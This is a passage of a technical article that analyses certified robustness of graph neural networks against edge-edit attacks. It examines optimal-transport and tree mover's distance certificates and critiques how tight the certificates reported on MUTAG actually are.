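OGW is still a non-convex problem, so the next step is to bound it from below. Each permitted $P$ has a fixed part, with $1/n$ in every entry, and a free part that depends on an orthogonal matrix $Q$ with $n-1$ rows. Multiplying out the objective gives one term quadratic in $Q$ and one linear in $Q$. Minimizing the two terms separately, each with its own $Q$, gives a lower bound because removing the requirement that they share a $Q$ can only lower the minimum. Sorting eigenvalues minimizes the quadratic term, and a singular value decomposition minimizes the linear one, in time proportional to $n^3$.

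Dropping the requirement on row and column sums as well gives the cruder bound $\frac1{n^2}\sum_i(\lambda_i-\mu_i)^2$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ are the sorted eigenvalues of $C$ and $D$. When $C$ and $D$ are adjacency matrices, this is the eigenvalue bound on edit distance from the previous section, multiplied by $2/n^2$.

Jin and colleagues measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds on OGW and GW for pairs of MUTAG molecules, using shortest-path distances. The gap was typically about 0.1 for OGW and about 1 for GW. The best earlier lower bound for GW takes time proportional to $n^5$.

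### A convex lower bound

The lower bound on OGW is not convex in $C$, so Jin and colleagues replace it with a convex function $\Omega(C)$, using the same biconjugate construction as the 2020 envelope of the margin. $\Omega(C)$ is $1/n^2$ times the squared distance from $C$ to a convex set that contains every relabelled copy of $D$. Since $\Omega$ is never larger than the bound it replaces, the threat set grows again.

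The loss can be large. The table gives the distance from the path to the star, with resistance as the base distance.

| Quantity | Path to star |
|---|---|
| GW, equal to the value for the best permutation | 0.375 |
| Lower bound on OGW | 0.206 |
| Eigenvalues alone | 0.186 |
| Convex bound $\Omega$ | 0.021 |

At a transport budget of 0.1, for example, the star is outside the true threat set but satisfies $\Omega\le0.1$. The convex bound also depends on which graph is the original. When the star is the original, $\Omega$ is 0.169 at the path.

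### Resistance distances and the matrix inverse

So far $C$ has been the unknown, but an attacker edits edges, so the program has to express how the distances depend on the edges. For shortest paths this is itself a discrete problem, while resistance distances require only a matrix inverse.

Let $L$ be the Laplacian of the edited graph, the degree matrix minus the adjacency matrix, and let $J$ be the matrix of ones. Then

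$$
\Phi=L+\tfrac1nJ,\qquad Y=\Phi^{-1},\qquad C_{ij}=Y_{ii}+Y_{jj}-2Y_{ij}.
$$

$\Phi$ is linear in the edges and $C$ is linear in $Y$, so the inverse is the only non-linear step. For positive definite matrices, $Y=\Phi^{-1}$ holds exactly when

$$
\mathrm{tr}(Y\Phi)-\log\det Y-\log\det\Phi\le n.
$$

To see this, let $\nu$ be an eigenvalue of $Y\Phi$. Each eigenvalue adds $\nu-\log\nu$ to the left-hand side, and this term is at least 1, with equality only at $\nu=1$. The left-hand side is therefore at least $n$, and it equals $n$ only if $Y\Phi$ is the identity matrix.

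Both logarithmic terms are convex, but the trace is not, because it equals $1+\sum_{i<j}A'_{ij}C_{ij}$, where $A'$ is the edited adjacency matrix, and both factors in each product are unknown. Jin and colleagues replace each $A'_{ij}$ with the lowest value the attacker can give it, which is 0 if the attacker may delete edges and $A_{ij}$ if the attacker may only insert them. This replacement can only lower the left-hand side, so every true pair of $\Phi$ and $Y$ still satisfies the constraint, along with many false ones. The enlarged convex region is the outer set for the matrix inverse.

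The final program minimises the convex envelope of the margin over $A'$ and $Y$, subject to the edge budgets, $\Omega(C)\le\delta$ and the relaxed constraint that links $Y$ to the edges. The entries of $A'$ may be fractions, which enlarges the threat set further.

### How little the final program excludes

These steps are all sound, but the last one makes the transport budget almost useless. If $Y$ keeps its value $Y_0$ from the original graph, then for any edited graph the resistances equal those of the original, so $\Omega=0$ and the transport constraint holds at every budget, even 0. It remains to check whether the relaxed constraint allows this mismatch between the edges and $Y$.

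If the attacker may delete edges, the trace has shrunk to 1 and the constraint becomes

$$
\det\Phi\ge e^{-(n-1)}\det\Phi_0,
$$

where $\Phi_0$ belongs to the original graph. By the matrix-tree theorem, $\det\Phi$ is $n$ times the number of spanning trees, the sets of $n-1$ edges that connect all the nodes. The edited graph therefore passes unless its number of spanning trees has fallen by a factor of more than $e^{n-1}$. For a molecule with 18 atoms this factor is about 24 million. A graph with 18 nodes and 20 edges has fewer than 120,000 spanning trees, and every connected graph has at least one, so no connected edited graph fails.

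If the attacker may only insert edges, the resistances across the original edges remain in the trace. They add up to $n-1$ by Foster's theorem, so the constraint reduces to $\det\Phi\ge\det\Phi_0$. Inserting edges never lowers the determinant, so every edited graph again satisfies the constraint.

For the path, the relaxed threat set therefore contains the star at a transport budget of 0, although the true discrepancy is 0.375. On sparse molecules, the program can certify little more than it could with the edge budgets alone. Jin and colleagues describe their relaxation as tight, but their direct test compares $\Omega$ with OGW at each edited graph's true resistances, so it doesn't examine the relaxed inverse.

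### The MUTAG experiment

Jin and colleagues tested the certificate on the 188 molecules of MUTAG, using 30% for training, 20% for validation and 50% for testing. The classifier was a graph convolutional network with one linear layer of 64 units and average pooling, which they trained for robustness. The attacker could flip one edge at each node and up to 10 in total, with a transport budget of 1 or 10.

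A matching attack flips edges greedily and uses an upper bound on OGW, so the graphs it produces are within the transport budget. The share of graphs that were neither certified nor successfully attacked rose with the total edge budget but stayed below 20%.

That share shows that the gap between the certificate and the attack is small, but not that the transport budget contributes anything, since the edge budgets may explain most of the certificates. Jin and colleagues report fewer certificates at a transport budget of 10 than at 1, but the program should give nearly the same result for both at its exact optimum. The difference may therefore come from the numerical search, which maximises a lower bound and can stop early.

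Their table of $\Omega$ for 12-node molecules shows signs of such early stopping. Two of the molecules have identical adjacency matrices, but their distances to the same third molecule are listed as 1.71 and 2.85. Evaluating $\Omega$ is a maximisation, so an unfinished search gives a value that is too low, which is safe in a certificate.

Accuracy was also low. The robust network classified 67.4% of molecules correctly, compared with 65.0% for a network that ignores edges and 82.6% for the best of the other models. Always predicting the more common class would be correct for about two thirds of them. On the paper's three other collections, the robust network was at most half a percentage point more accurate than the network that ignores edges.

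They tested only a network with one linear layer. The margin envelope also exists for one layer with ReLU, but its gap is larger. Deeper networks would need a new envelope, but the transport constraints would stay the same.

The edge budgets limit the guarantee in another way. Jin and colleagues object that counting edge flips ignores isomorphism, and they point to pairs of molecules that are 10 flips apart with $\Omega=0$. They take these pairs to be isomorphic, although $\Omega=0$ does not prove this because $\Omega$ is only a lower bound. Their attacker must still respect the edge budgets as well as the transport budget. With fixed labels, a total budget of 4 excludes a relabelled copy 10 flips away, with or without the transport budget. The prediction on that copy is safe because the network is invariant.

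### Why this is not an edit-distance guarantee

Deleting a bridge, an edge whose removal disconnects the graph, takes only one edit, but no current can then flow between the two parts, so the resistance between them is infinite. The discrepancy is therefore infinite too, and no finite transport budget covers this edit. Every edge of the path is a bridge, and so is every molecular bond that is not part of a ring.

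Edits that keep the graph connected don't follow the order of edit distance either. These are the exact GW discrepancies from the four-node path, with resistance as the base:

| Edited graph | Edit distance | GW discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Three-leaf star | 2 | 0.375 |
| Path with {1,3} inserted | 1 | 0.486 |
| Path with {1,4} inserted | 1 | 0.906 |
| Path with any edge deleted | 1 | infinite |

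At a transport budget of 0.4, the threat set contains the star but none of the graphs that are one edit away, so a certificate for this set would not guarantee robustness to single edge edits.

A large finite distance could replace the infinite one, as Jin and colleagues suggest for disconnected graphs in general. The discrepancy would then be finite, but deleting a single bridge could still use up almost any reasonable budget. The outer set would also need a new derivation, because it depends on the inverse of a connected graph's matrix.

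### Tree mover's distance

In *Tree Mover's Distance*, Chuang and Jegelka (2022) avoid the quadratic problem by comparing nodes through their computation trees. A node's computation tree has the node as its root, the node's neighbours as children, their neighbours as grandchildren, and so on. Nodes can appear more than once. An $L$-layer message-passing network uses only the first $L+1$ levels.

The distance between two trees $T_a$ and $T_b$ with root attributes $x_a$ and $x_b$ is recursive:

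$$
\mathrm{TD}(T_a,T_b)=\lVert x_a-x_b\rVert+w\cdot\mathrm{OT}(\mathcal T_a,\mathcal T_b).
$$

Here $\mathcal T_a$ and $\mathcal T_b$ are the collections of subtrees below the two roots, and $w$ is a weight that depends on the level. OT (optimal transport) is the lowest total cost of matching the two collections, where the cost of each pair is again TD. If one root has fewer children, we pad its collection with blank trees, each a single node with attribute 0. At the last level, TD depends only on the attributes. Tree mover's distance (TMD) is the same optimal transport cost between the computation trees of all nodes in one graph and those of all nodes in the other.

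At each level, the cost of a pair doesn't depend on the other pairs, so the problem is linear and the recursion takes polynomial time. Chuang and Jegelka measured an average of 0.34 seconds per pair of molecules with about 30 nodes, and 32 seconds per pair of graphs with about 284.

With two levels, a weight of 1 and the attribute 1 at every node, two trees differ only in their number of children, so TD is the difference between the two nodes' degrees. TMD is the sum of the differences between sorted degrees, which is 2 for the path and the star. This sum is twice the degree bound on edit distance from the previous section.

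Two different graphs can have distance 0, as the six-node cycle and two separate triangles do, because every node in both has the same computation tree. A standard message-passing network can't tell them apart either, so treating them as the same doesn't weaken its guarantee.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the distance between two inputs. Chuang and Jegelka prove such a bound for a network whose layers compute

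$$
h_v'=\varphi_l\Big(h_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u\Big),
$$

followed by a sum over all nodes and a final function $\varphi_{L+1}$. If each $\varphi_l$ has Lipschitz constant $K_l$ and $s(G)$ is the network's output, then

$$
|s(G)-s(G')|\le K_1K_2\cdots K_{L+1}\;\mathrm{TMD}(G,G').
$$

The level weights in TMD come from Pascal's triangle. With two layers, a neighbour's attribute can reach the root through either layer, so it counts twice. The attribute of a neighbour's neighbour must pass through both layers, so it counts once. The weights are therefore 2 at the first step down the tree and ½ at the next.

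For networks with several layers, the bound requires that the inner functions map 0 to 0, which excludes ordinary bias terms. Without this condition, the first layer could output 1 at every node regardless of its input, and so have Lipschitz constant 0. The second layer would then count each node's neighbours, and the network's output could differ between graphs even though the bound is 0.

Suppose the sign of $s(G)$ decides between two classes, and let $K$ be the product of the constants. The class cannot change while $\mathrm{TMD}(G,G')<|s(G)|/K$. With more classes, if $K$ is a Lipschitz constant for every score, a margin $m$ changes by at most $2K$ times the distance, so the certified radius is $m/(2K)$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for vector inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes such a radius as a lower bound on the distance to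 the decision boundary, and notes that computing it takes one forward pass once the constant is known.

This radius yields an edit-distance certificate if we can bound how far one edit moves the graph in TMD. With one layer and the attribute 1 everywhere, an edit changes two degrees by 1 each, so it moves the graph by at most 2. Consider the score

$$
s(G)=2.5-\sum_v\mathrm{ReLU}(d_v-2),
$$

where $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$. A one-layer network of the above form can compute it with $K=1$. On the path the score is 2.5. One edit lowers it by at most 2, so the positive class is certified at budget 1, for deletions and insertions and under any relabelling. Two edits could lower it by 4 according to the bound, so there is no certificate at budget 2. In fact two edits lower it by at most 2, and the true radius is 2.

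The bound weakens quickly with depth. If no node has more than $D$ neighbours and every attribute is 1, Chuang and Jegelka's bound for a deleted edge is at most $2L(1+D)^{L-1}$ for a network with $L$ layers. For $D=3$ the values are:

| Layers | Bound on the change in TMD from one deletion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 96 |
| 4 | 512 |

A three-layer network with $K=1$ would need a score above 96 to certify a single deletion in this way. An insertion raises the degrees of two nodes, so its bound can be even larger.

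Chuang and Jegelka's measurements look much tighter. On MUTAG, TMD correlated strongly with the change in the network's output, and their Lipschitz bound stayed fairly close to the changes they observed after random edits. But they estimated the Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of output change to distance in a sample of graph pairs. The measurements therefore show typical sensitivity but do not certify any prediction, because the true constant may be higher and a radius based on the estimate may be too large.

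Most later work with such distances concerns generalisation, the difference between a model's errors on training data and new data. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) generalises TMD and derives error bounds that depend on the distance between training and test graphs. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes bounds that use a related tree distance and require only equicontinuity, a weaker condition than having a Lipschitz constant. Equicontinuity guarantees that small enough changes to the graph have small effects, but it does not by itself give a number to use as a radius.

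Few papers measure the tightness of these certificates, either. According to *Learning Graded Sparse Mechanisms* (2026), theorems that cover the whole space of graphs need so many small regions that nobody reports their values on a benchmark. Where a related method does report useful values, it again estimates the Lipschitz constant from data.

### Is the soft matching necessary?

Schuchardt and colleagues object that soft matchings weaken the guarantee and are unnecessary if the model is equivariant. Their objection applies to the whole transport approach.

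The objection is right for edit distance, since an invariant network with an edge-flip certificate needs no transport budget. It is less accurate about where the 2022 certificate loses precision. With resistance distances, soft matchings are no better than permutations, and the loss comes from the convex bound and the relaxed inverse.

A transport budget arguably describes a different kind of small change from an edit budget. Deleting one edge from a complete graph with 20 nodes raises the resistance between the edge's ends from 0.10 to 0.11. Deleting one edge from a 20-node cycle raises it from 0.95 to 19. Both are single edits, but in a power grid only the second would matter much. Schuchardt and colleagues' definition allows this view. It minimises a distance over relabellings of the nodes, which has no effect if the distance already ignores node labels, so they regard earlier results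 for transport distances as compatible with their own.

Equivariance alone doesn't solve the resulting problem, because one still has to find the worst graph among those whose resistances have changed little. Some of these graphs can have many edited edges, so the certificate can't rely on a small edge budget. It also needs a relaxation that ties each edited graph to its own resistances, which the 2022 program doesn't provide.
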